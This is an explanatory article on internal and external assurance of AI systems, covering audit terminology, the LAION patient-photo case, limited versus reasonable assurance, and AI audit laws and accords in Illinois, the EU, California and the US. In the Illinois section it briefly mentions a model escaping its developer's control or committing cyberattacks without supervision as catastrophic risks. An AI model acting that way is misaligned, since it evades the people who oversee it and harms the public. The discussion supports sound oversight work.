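# Internal and external assurance of AI systems: checking data quality, privacy and potential harms

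## What internal and external assurance mean

AI assurance means gathering and weighing evidence so that people can judge whether a claim about an AI system, or about how its developer built it, is justified. The claim might concern the data behind a model, its error rate or the safeguards around a product. Assurance is internal when the developer's own staff do it, whether or not they belong to the team that built the system. In external, or third-party, assurance, the assessors come from outside the developer. They include firms the developer hires, officials, and researchers or journalists who act without the developer's invitation. Much of the vocabulary comes from accounting, where companies have long paid outside firms to examine their books, but people working on AI have not yet agreed on how to use it.

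### Assurance, audit, evaluation and verification

Accountants define assurance fairly narrowly. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets their rules for checking things other than past financial statements in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). Under this standard, a practitioner in an assurance engagement collects enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion, and that conclusion must raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for what is being examined. An engineer who checks her own dataset and tells only her team has not carried out an assurance engagement in this sense. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that would cover her check, since it includes any technique, activity or process for evaluating and assuring the expected properties of an AI system throughout its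 life.

Kim and colleagues also separate assurance from audit. Audits concentrate on what a system produces, mostly happen after release, and look for failures to comply, with a threat of punishment. Assurance also covers the process behind the system and runs throughout development, with the assessor and developer working together on improvements. On this view, an audit is one large part of assurance.

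The point about process is the most useful of these, because evidence that a developer's filter works and that staff run it every time applies to the next dataset as well, while a search of a finished dataset that turns up nothing bad covers only that dataset. The point about timing fits actual usage less well. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a review that includes 341 academic audit studies, describes audits before deployment, during staged redesign and after wide adoption. It is safer to define an audit as a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a conclusion, regardless of when it takes place.

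The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, complained in *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) that people used "audit" loosely for two different jobs. Compliance assurance checks a system against an existing standard. Risk assurance is an open-ended examination of how the system works and what could go wrong.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also distinguish verification from evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or characterising something. They apply the term to organisations as well as models, though in its narrower sense it means measuring how a model or system behaves. If a tester prompts a model ten thousand times for patients' details and gets none, the evaluation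 is reassuring, but it does not verify that the training data held no such details. The model may have seen them without learning them well enough to repeat, or may have learned to refuse.

### One claim and five checkers

Suppose a developer states that its training data contains no medical records. Before anyone can check this, someone has to decide what counts as a medical record. Accountants call such benchmarks "criteria". A hospital file surely counts, but it is less obvious whether a surgeon's photograph of a patient does, or a forum post in which someone describes their own diagnosis.

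The photograph example comes from a real case. In September 2022 an artist known as Lapine searched LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to web images that developers use to train image generators. As Ars Technica reported in *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022), she found two pictures of her face that her doctor had taken in 2013 and that she had authorised only for his private use. The reporters confirmed her find and came across thousands of similar patient photographs. LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, hosts only the images' web addresses, so the criteria would also have to define "contains".

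Five kinds of people might check the developer's claim. The usual arrangements look like this:

| Checker | What they can see | Who pays them | Whom they report to | What they can make the company do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who built the dataset | Raw files, filters, logs, discarded material | The company | Their own managers | Nothing by right, but they can fix the data themselves |
| Separate internal team | In principle, whatever it asks for | The company | Senior management or the board | Respond to findings, if the board backs the team |
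| Hired auditor | What the contract covers | Usually the company | The client, sometimes also the public | Nothing directly, but the auditor can refuse a favourable conclusion |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand | The state | Government, legislature, courts | Correct, withdraw or pay, within its legal powers |
| Uninvited researcher | Public data and the public product | A university, newspaper or charity, or nobody | Readers | Nothing, except through publicity |

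The engineers are in the best position to know what the dataset looked like before cleaning. They can list the websites the crawler visited, search for hospital letterheads and delete the matching documents the same afternoon. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) classes such checks as a first-party audit, or self-assessment, and notes the conflict of interest in making one's own weaknesses visible. An engineer who finds a problem has found her own mistake and has probably delayed a training run. Engineers also tend to test a filter on the kinds of record they had in mind when they wrote it.

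A separate internal team can rerun that filter and take any disagreement to someone senior to the engineers. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes how large firms arrange this, with internal auditors who are highly independent of management and report directly to the governing body. Verma, Padh and Thelisson write in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that companies rarely share the results of internal audits and that the public does not regard those audits as credible or independent.

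What a hired auditor can check depends mostly on the access they are given. With black-box access, an auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as samples of logs, and white-box access lets the auditor see all of the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of the leading models had only black-box access. An auditor with black-box access could prompt the model for medical records but could not check the claim about the training data, because that requires the data itself or good records of it.

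The largest difference between a regulator and a hired auditor is that a regulator with the right legal powers does not need the company's consent. These powers vary by place. Verma and colleagues describe how the European Union's AI Act lets independent organisations designated by member states examine the technical documentation and development procedures of certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. China's 2023 rules on generative AI provide for security assessments and inspections. Regulators often lack staff, and Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to recruit and keep people who understand the newest systems.

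Lapine was an uninvited checker, and she succeeded because LAION-5B is public. Public access also allowed researchers at Stanford University to find more than 1,000 illegal images of child sexual abuse in the dataset, as Fortune (2023) reported. Most developers do not disclose their training data, so many data audits, as Birhane and colleagues observe, study open datasets and try to generalise to the rest of the industry. Lapine's proof gave her no power over the outcome. When a friend of hers asked how to remove the pictures, a LAION engineer replied that the best way was to ask the hosting website to take them down. Uninvited researchers also lack legal protection and, as Birhane and colleagues add, may face retaliation from the company.

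### Outside a company and independent of it

Independence is freedom from financial, career and reporting ties that could bias a finding. Being outside the company does not guarantee it. The company being audited usually pays the hired auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that even if the fee does not depend on the result, the auditor may expect future work or continued access to depend on favourable findings. A regulator takes no money from the company but may answer to politicians who want a particular result. An academic may own shares in the developer, as many experts on frontier AI do. An internal team with secure jobs and a direct line to the board could well be freer to report bad news than a small firm that depends on one client for its income. Brundage and colleagues still consider in-house audit teams too dependent to provide credible assurance on their own.

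Several writers label auditors according to their independence, but their labels conflict. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls an auditor hired by the company "external" and uses "third-party" for one the company did not hire, such as a regulator or journalist. Birhane and colleagues call the hired auditor "internal" because of the contract with the company. By their test, even the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires are internal. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts the work of outside contractors as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call a paid consultant's audit "third party" but would not consider it external oversight.

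"Third-party" can also imply less independence than most readers would assume. Kim and colleagues use it for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department would qualify. *Pragmatic auditing* classes that colleague as an internal, second-party auditor. A company that advertises "third-party assurance" therefore doesn't tell its customers much unless it also says where the assessors work, who chose them and who paid them.

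Among the five checkers, insiders see more and can act earlier, but outsiders generally have less stake in the answer. In *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommends a mix of internal and independent evaluation, and notes that independent evaluators can verify a company's internal assessments.

### What the checks look for

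Dataset faults are defects in the data used to train or test a model. Some are errors, such as a scan labelled "healthy" that shows a tumour. A dataset may leave out a group of people, so that the system works worse for them, or contain many copies of one item, which then counts for more than it should. Test questions may leak into the training data, and the model then scores well because it was trained on the answers. The data may also include unlawful material, like the images the Stanford researchers found, or material someone planted to change the model's behaviour. Assessors trace many of these faults through provenance, the record of where data came from, on what terms, and what people did to it afterwards. In Lapine's case the record stops early, and she suspects that the pictures left her surgeon's practice after he died in 2018.

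Privacy problems concern personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Harm can begin when a developer collects the data without a proper basis, even if nobody ever sees it again. A separate problem is exposure of the data to people who should not have it, through a leak or through the model's own answers. One cause of exposure is memorisation, in which the model stores training examples closely enough that someone can reproduce them. Fortune (2024) reported that models had repeated medical records and personal photographs when prompted. An assessor who cannot see the training data may still try membership inference, a test of whether a particular record was in it.

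A system's actions can also harm users or third parties, even when its data is clean and there is no privacy breach. Brundage and colleagues list assistance with cyberattacks, irreversible deletion of important files, emotional dependence on a chatbot and facilitation of self-harm. Assessors often search for these harms by red-teaming, which means looking for a system's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm.

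The categories overlap. Lapine's photographs were both a dataset fault and a privacy problem, because nobody had the right to put them there. If an image generator had reproduced her face in someone else's advertisement, they would have led to a further harm.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

A report's level of assurance is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, given the evidence the assessor examined. For example, an assessor's report that they found no medical records deserves more confidence after a three-month search than after a one-hour search. Accountants have long used two levels of assurance, and Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels.

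Both of the accountants' levels depend on what IAASB calls engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. "Materially" roughly means wrong enough to matter to the people relying on the information. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk, usually running fewer tests or taking smaller samples, and gives a weaker conclusion. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), offers model wording for each. In the limited version, the practitioner states that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement. In the reasonable version, the practitioner affirms that "in our opinion"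 the company's statement is reasonably stated. The materiality threshold is the same for both. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, since the risk never falls to zero.

The weaker wording can mean very little for a claim like the one about medical records. Suppose that 5,000 of five billion images are patient photographs, or one in a million, a plausible scale given what Ars Technica's reporters found. An auditor who checks 10,000 images at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the photographs. The auditor could then truthfully report that "nothing came to our attention", but this would be almost no evidence that the photographs are absent. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would need a random sample of about three million images.

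Random sampling is a poor way to look for something so rare. Lapine found her pictures with a reverse image search. An auditor aiming at reasonable assurance would do something similar on a large scale, searching for the typical marks of medical files, tracing the websites they tend to come from, and running known records through the developer's filter to see how many it catches. This requires access to the data and the tools. Under ISAE 3000, if a practitioner cannot obtain the intended level of assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, they must either decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

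## Deciding which claims need an outside check

A large developer makes hundreds of claims about its data and models, more than outsiders could ever examine. Its own staff should check all of them, since they can start early and fix what they find. Only some also need an outside check. A developer can pick those out by taking its claims one at a time, and so can a customer deciding what to ask for before signing a contract:

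1. List the claims that people outside the company will rely on. They turn up in contracts, privacy policies, filings with regulators and model cards, which are the documents that describe a new model and its test results. Reword each claim until it could turn out to be false. "We take privacy seriously" gives a checker nothing to test, but "we delete chats after 30 days" does.
2. Ask who holds the evidence. Anyone with access to a product can test how it behaves. Only insiders, and people they let in, can inspect the training data or the servers.
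3. Ask who gains from a favourable answer. If the people doing the check would lose a sale or a launch date over bad news, their word alone is weak evidence.
4. Ask how bad an error would be, who would suffer from it and whether anyone could undo it.
5. Find out whether a law, contract or public promise already requires an outside check, and whether the required check would cover this particular claim.

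Few laws require outside checks yet. Starting in 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require the largest developers to hire auditors every year to examine how they manage catastrophic risks. The European Union's AI Act will require an outside assessment of some biometric systems, which identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Neither law covers most of what a chatbot company tells the public about its data.

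Here is how the procedure might come out for six claims, two each about data, privacy and harms:

| Claim | Who holds the evidence | Who gains from a yes | If the claim is wrong | Outside check required? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: "Our training data contains no medical records" | The developer | The developer | Patients lose their privacy, and the model may need retraining | Not usually | Outside, with access to the data |
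| Data: "Duplicates make up less than 1% of our training text" | The developer | The developer, slightly | The company wastes some computing power | No | Internal |
| Privacy: "We delete users' chats after 30 days" | The developer | The developer | A later leak exposes chats that users thought were gone | Not usually | Outside, with access to servers and backups |
| Privacy: "The chatbot won't reveal private people's home addresses" | Anyone can try it, but the developer knows which addresses to try | The developer | Stalking or harassment | Not usually | Internal, with the test published so that outsiders can repeat it |
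| Harm: "The model gives no expert-level help with biological weapons" | The developer and a few specialists | The developer | Possibly mass deaths | Partly, in Illinois from 2028 | Outside, before release |
| Harm: "Our face-matching system works as well for women as for men" | The developer, and buyers with their own test photos | The developer | Police stop or arrest the wrong person | Sometimes, in the EU from December 2027 | Outside, with photos the developer has not seen |

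Users can't check whether their chats have been deleted, but the claim looks routine, so a company might not think to have it checked outside. Its engineers may confirm that a chat disappears from the app without looking at the backups. An outside auditor could open an account, type a distinctive phrase into the chatbot and search every copy of the database for it on day 31.

For cases in the middle, a rough calculation helps. An outside check is worth buying if it costs less than the chance that a serious error has survived the internal check, times the chance that outsiders would catch it, times the damage it would do. If those chances are 5% and 60%, a $200,000 check pays for itself when the error would do more than about $6.7 million of damage. On these figures, it isn't worth hiring an auditor to count extra duplicates that waste 1% of a $50 million training run, because they cost only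 $500,000. An outside check for medical records is worth buying, because repeating the whole run without them would cost $50 million.

These numbers are invented, and two of them deserve scrutiny in any real case. The 60% depends on the auditor's access, and for the medical records it would fall to almost zero with only black-box access. The damage figure depends on whose losses are counted. A company that counts only its own losses may decline a check that would be well worth the money to the patients. This is probably the best reason for lawmakers, rather than developers, to make some of these decisions.

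### Secrecy, cost, speed and standards

One good reason for developers to do most checking themselves is secrecy. Training data and model internals are valuable, and every additional person who sees them could leak them. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details should stay confidential, but they treat this as an argument for outside auditors. If a company can't publish the evidence, someone has to check it on the public's behalf. They add that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who try to break into a company's computers at its request. The Illinois law similarly requires a developer to give its auditor unredacted documents, but lets the developer forbid note-taking and copying and insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises.

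Secrecy is harder to handle when the private information belongs to people outside the company. An auditor who reads through a dataset to look for medical records may expose the patients the check is meant to protect. The company can reduce that risk by running the auditor's search on its own machines and showing the auditor only the suspicious items, but the auditor then has to trust that the company searched all the data.

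Cost is a bigger problem for small developers, because auditors have to learn how a company's systems work before testing them, and that takes time even at a small company. Illinois exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less. For the largest companies, the fee matters less than the shortage of qualified auditors. An expert who spends a month checking for duplicate data can't spend that month testing for biological weapons risks. Brundage and colleagues list expanding audit firms quickly without lowering quality among the field's most urgent problems.

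Speed is the best argument for internal checks. A developer may change its model, filters or surrounding software every week, and its own staff can rerun a test after each change. Brundage and colleagues concede that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit reports to list the conditions under which the findings hold and to expire when those conditions change, with automated monitoring between the deeper reviews. Even so, outsiders are unlikely to match the speed of a team that works alongside the engineers. Outsiders do better at checking things that change slowly, such as whether the company runs its filter on every new dataset and who can overrule the result.

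The last argument is that there are no agreed criteria to audit against. BSA, a trade group for software companies, has called mandatory outside audits premature for this reason. Without shared criteria, two competent auditors could examine the same model and disagree, and a company could choose the more lenient one. This objection is much stronger against a broad claim such as "our model is safe" than against "we delete chats after 30 days", for which the parties can write criteria in an afternoon. Waiting for agreed criteria would also slow progress toward them, since people usually learn what a good standard should contain by doing audits and seeing what they missed. Brundage and colleagues share part of this worry, and warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

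### Self-interest, blind spots and experience elsewhere

None of this gives a customer a reason to believe what a developer reports about itself. Brundage and colleagues compare internal checks to students marking their own homework, and say that such checks have a mixed record in other industries. They add that publishing more information doesn't solve the problem, because outsiders can't tell whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

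Hiring an outsider reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026), an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, cites this as evidence that auditors have their reputations to lose. The case is at least equally good evidence that a famous outside firm with a great deal to lose can still approve false accounts.

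Honest insiders can also miss things because they think alike. If the engineers had only hospital letterheads in mind when they wrote their filter, a colleague from another department may question that definition. But that colleague has probably sat through the same presentations, so an outsider is more likely to ask about forum posts or photographs. Outsiders have less of this advantage if they used to work at the same company or learned the same methods, so a hospital archivist might be more useful for checking this claim than another machine-learning engineer.

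Outside assessors also work with more than one company. An auditor who has watched the same kind of filter fail at three developers knows to check it at the fourth, while an internal team learns mostly from its own mistakes. Confidentiality agreements can stop the auditor from describing one developer's mistake to another, but the auditor can still test for it. Brundage and colleagues hope that auditing will help standards improve as evidence about real-world outcomes comes in, which would require auditors to share at least general lessons.

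On balance, the arguments for internal checks mostly affect how to arrange outside checks and how many to buy. They justify relying on internal checks alone when an error would mainly hurt the company itself, or when anyone who doubts the claim can test it.

### What developers and outsiders publish

It would matter less who orders the checks if outsiders already covered whatever developers neglect. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined how far they do. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing foundation models, which are general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. They compared these with 248 sources that appeared after release, and they also interviewed developers. Using one standard scheme, they scored the coverage of seven topics:

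- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance across groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content

Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it was getting worse. But only developers could report with authority on where their data came from, what their systems cost, what infrastructure they used and how they treated content moderators. In interviews, developers indicated that these disclosures were a low priority unless they helped sell the product or the company needed them for compliance.

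The difference in rigour is probably smaller than it looks. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside research on each topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, though they also added leaderboards and some papers that team members suggested. For developers, they included blog posts and press releases. A peer-reviewed paper found by searching for bias evaluations is bound to cover bias in more detail than a launch announcement does. The study also measured what developers published, and some may have run tests they didn't publish.

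"Third-party" was a broad category too. In 20 of the 248 later sources, a developer tested its own model alongside its rivals', and Reuel and colleagues counted the rivals' results as third-party. A competitor is outside the company, but it gains from an unfavourable result. The study provides no evidence about claims like the one on biological weapons. Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations that developers carried out with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, because these dealt with subjects like biosecurity.

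These objections don't affect the finding about provenance, because outsiders can't learn by prompting a model which websites a company copied or what licences it had. The finding also helps in choosing among the six claims. Academics are likely to test whether a widely available chatbot reveals addresses even if nobody asks them to, but nobody will test the claims about medical records and deleted chats unless the developer gives them access to its files. A company that can afford only two outside checks of its data and privacy claims should spend the money on these two.

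### Laws that require an outside check

In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) found that Illinois had the only AI law in the United States that required third-party audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York had already imposed transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers, but neither state had required them to hire auditors.

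The Illinois law's audit rule applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit duty begins. Because the framework and the audit become compulsory on the same day, the first auditors may have only a few months of practice to examine.

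The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. Having thousands of patient photographs in a training set would fall well outside this definition.

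Even for biological weapons, the audit is in effect mostly an outside check on the company's internal assurance. The auditor examines compliance with the law, which largely requires the company to follow its own framework. The company decides in that framework what level of capability would count as dangerous and what it will do about it, so a developer that promises less has fewer commitments to breach. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to make the framework work. The audit rule does not require the auditor to test a model. However, the same part of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could ask whether the company had good grounds for what it told the public about weapons.

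Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If it skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Those maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and the largest developers earn far more. Publication may worry them more than the fine. A company may follow a federal rule instead of the state law only if Illinois officials have designated that rule and it requires equivalent independent audits.

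The EU's AI Act divides high-risk systems between internal and external assurance. Before selling such a system, a developer has to establish that it meets the Act's requirements, some of which concern data quality. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, developers make this assessment themselves under Article 43, through a procedure called "internal control".

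The rules differ for biometric systems, whose developers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied the EU's harmonised standards (technical standards that accompany the Act) or substitute specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The notified body examines the developer's documentation and quality management, and can get full access to training and test data when necessary. AI in products that already require outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, goes through those checks. A biometrics developer without a standard to follow loses the right to assess itself, so European lawmakers reached the opposite conclusion from BSA about missing standards.

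Under the original timetable, these duties would have started in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

### Promises to hire outsiders

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on the safety of their most advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.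 An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three layers and makes sure the company deals with the issues.

The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some after a meeting on 3 December, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will put the technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held the board committee's first review of compliance. The auditors will therefore be hired up to a month before the standards they need are in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model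 safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The only areas the accord names are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into systems they should not enter, so a company could keep every promise without letting an outsider check its claims about medical records or deleted chats.

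According to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The clause doesn't define independence or set qualifications, and it lets each company choose its auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about what she considers a giant loophole in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her own firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors. But Brundage and colleagues had called for something similar months before the accord, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation.

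The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to supplement their own testing with tests by qualified independent evaluators. A company can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early and could not find qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. While evaluators are scarce, this second exception could apply often. The code still asks for outsiders to test the model itself, which the accord and the Illinois law do not require.

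### Laws that prepare for outside checks

California and Virginia have focused first on the organisations that audit AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills with different purposes on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, a new kind of body that would assess AI systems and models. According to the Transparency Coalition, the law has a state agency bring together working groups to set standards and procedures for these organisations. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that the framework starts on 1 January and is voluntary, so developers do not have to hire one of these organisations.

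A California State Assembly committee analysed an earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813, which would have created a new state commission with two sets of standards. The minimum standards would have covered compliance with California law, and the advanced ones would have been for systems that go well beyond it. A company could have used the advanced standards to show customers that it had done more than the law required.

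The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported. It also prohibits anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition. The law therefore binds auditors, but developers may still decide not to have an audit.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. The Transparency Coalition reports that HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could take up in early 2027. DLA Piper describes another Virginia measure, SB 384, as an order to evaluate whether a system of verification organisations would be feasible and what effect it would have. The difference could matter because a feasibility study can end with a recommendation that the state do nothing.

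Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act" that would combine the Illinois and California approaches. DLA Piper explains that the federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, and large frontier developers would have to hire them for audits. If Congress passed the draft in that form, and Illinois officials accepted the federal audits as equivalent to their own, a developer could satisfy both governments with one audit.

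## Organising internal assurance

A developer's own staff do most of the checking, so the company has to decide which of them do it, whom they report to and who must act on what they find. Large firms in other industries often divide responsibility for risk using the three lines model, which spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

### The three lines

The first line is the people who build and run the product. They are responsible for its risks, so a model's research lead answers for its faults as well as its performance. The second line consists of specialists in risk, law and compliance, who draft rules, advise the builders and monitor whether they follow the rules. Both lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which checks the first two lines and reports to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

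In this section, "internal audit" means a particular team. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that people outside corporate governance use the term for any audit by a company's own staff. A company can therefore truthfully say that it does internal audits even if nobody reports to the board about them.

At a company that makes a chatbot, the work might be split like this:

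| | Data | Privacy | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders (first line) | Filter the training data and record where each file came from | Delete old chats, including the copies in backups | Test the model and add safeguards |
| Risk and compliance staff (second line) | Define "medical record" and sample what the filter let through | Train engineers in data protection law and track missed deletions | Set the results that would block a release and question how the builders read their tests |
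| Internal audit (third line) | Check that staff ran the filter on every dataset and that the sampling would catch a failure | Follow a test chat through every database | Hire a red team to look for risks that everyone else missed |

Boards need internal audit because most of their members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. For example, if the chief risk officer says that the filter removes 99% of medical records, the head of internal audit might add that the engineers measured this only on hospital letters, so nobody knows how many photographs got through.

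The three lines of defence model is widely used, but there is little good evidence that it works. Schuett's earlier paper, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. He found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone, and some of it is weak. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did, but this does not show that audits reduced accidents. Critics also argue that extra layers let everyone assume that someone else is in charge, and that risk staff may not realise they see only what the builders choose to show them.

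Small companies may struggle to fill all three roles. Schuett suggests that a research lab without an audit team could give the job to at least one person. That person may also have other duties, a problem the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, addressed when it updated the model in July 2026. Its *Statements of Position* call for safeguards whenever the head of internal audit takes on second-line work. For example, someone who wrote the rule for deleting chats shouldn't audit it. Internal auditors may give advice but must not make management's decisions, according to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). An auditor who had approved a launch would have trouble telling the board later that it was a mistake.

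### An audit in five stages

The three lines model sets out who should check a system but gives little guidance on how. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe a process for auditing an AI system while a company is still developing it. Most of the team worked at Google, and they borrowed from aerospace, medicine and finance. Later writers on internal AI audits, including Schuett, cite their work. A common process could also make internal audits more credible, since Verma and colleagues say outsiders doubt them partly because they differ between companies.

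Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

The audit begins with scoping. The product team gives the auditors its requirements and the ethical principles it is supposed to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which describes who could be harmed and how badly. These documents help the auditors decide where to look for harm. The photo booth seems unlikely to cause more than inconvenience, while a bad screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

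In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built what and interview them. They produce a map of the people involved, notes from the interviews and the start of a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and what would happen if it did. They use the list to decide what to test first. The photo booth already looks less harmless, because it may not work for people with autism or people whose culture has different norms about smiling.

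Next, the auditors collect artefacts, meaning the documents that the developers should have written during development. These include model cards, and datasheets that describe where a dataset came from and what it contains. The auditors make a checklist of what exists and what is missing, and use it to decide whether they can start testing or must first get the product team to fill the gaps. For the photo booth, the datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors should test it on older customers. This stage matters most for a claim like "our training data contains no medical records", because if nobody recorded the sources, the auditors have to search the data itself.

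During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they listed. For the screening tool, they might vary details in made-up profiles to see whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. They then rate each failure as high, medium or low risk, according to its likelihood and severity, in a chart that shows which problems most need fixing.

In the last stage, reflection, auditors and engineers together write a plan for reducing the risks. The auditors put the documents from every stage into a design history file and summarise them in a final report. Management uses the plan and the report to decide whether to release the product, change it or cancel it. The photo booth might be released after its makers retrain the model on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use the smile trigger. The company might well cancel the screening tool.

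Because both projects are invented, they can't show that the process catches more faults than ordinary testing would. Raji and colleagues also leave open the hard question of how small the gap in error rates between groups must be before a company can release a system, though they suggest setting thresholds, as safety engineers do. The process is also deliberately slow, which makes it difficult to use at a company that changes its model every week. Such a company could do the full audit once and repeat only the stages that a change affects.

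### A proposal for frontier companies

Frontier companies, which develop the most advanced models, seemed to have no internal audit teams when Schuett examined their public documents. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) describes what such a team might look like. It draws mainly on auditing standards and experience in other industries, so its options still need to be tried out.

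Gomez and colleagues divide the subject matter into three levels. A model-level audit examines what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. It gives the most direct evidence of danger but goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around the safeguards. A system-level audit covers the controls around the model, such as access restrictions, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit checks whether the right people make the decisions, with the right information. This kind is the cheapest and stays valid longest, but a company could have a well-run safety committee and monitoring that doesn't work. Gomez and colleagues are mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, but a promise to delete chats would fit the system level if the company included it in the audit plan.

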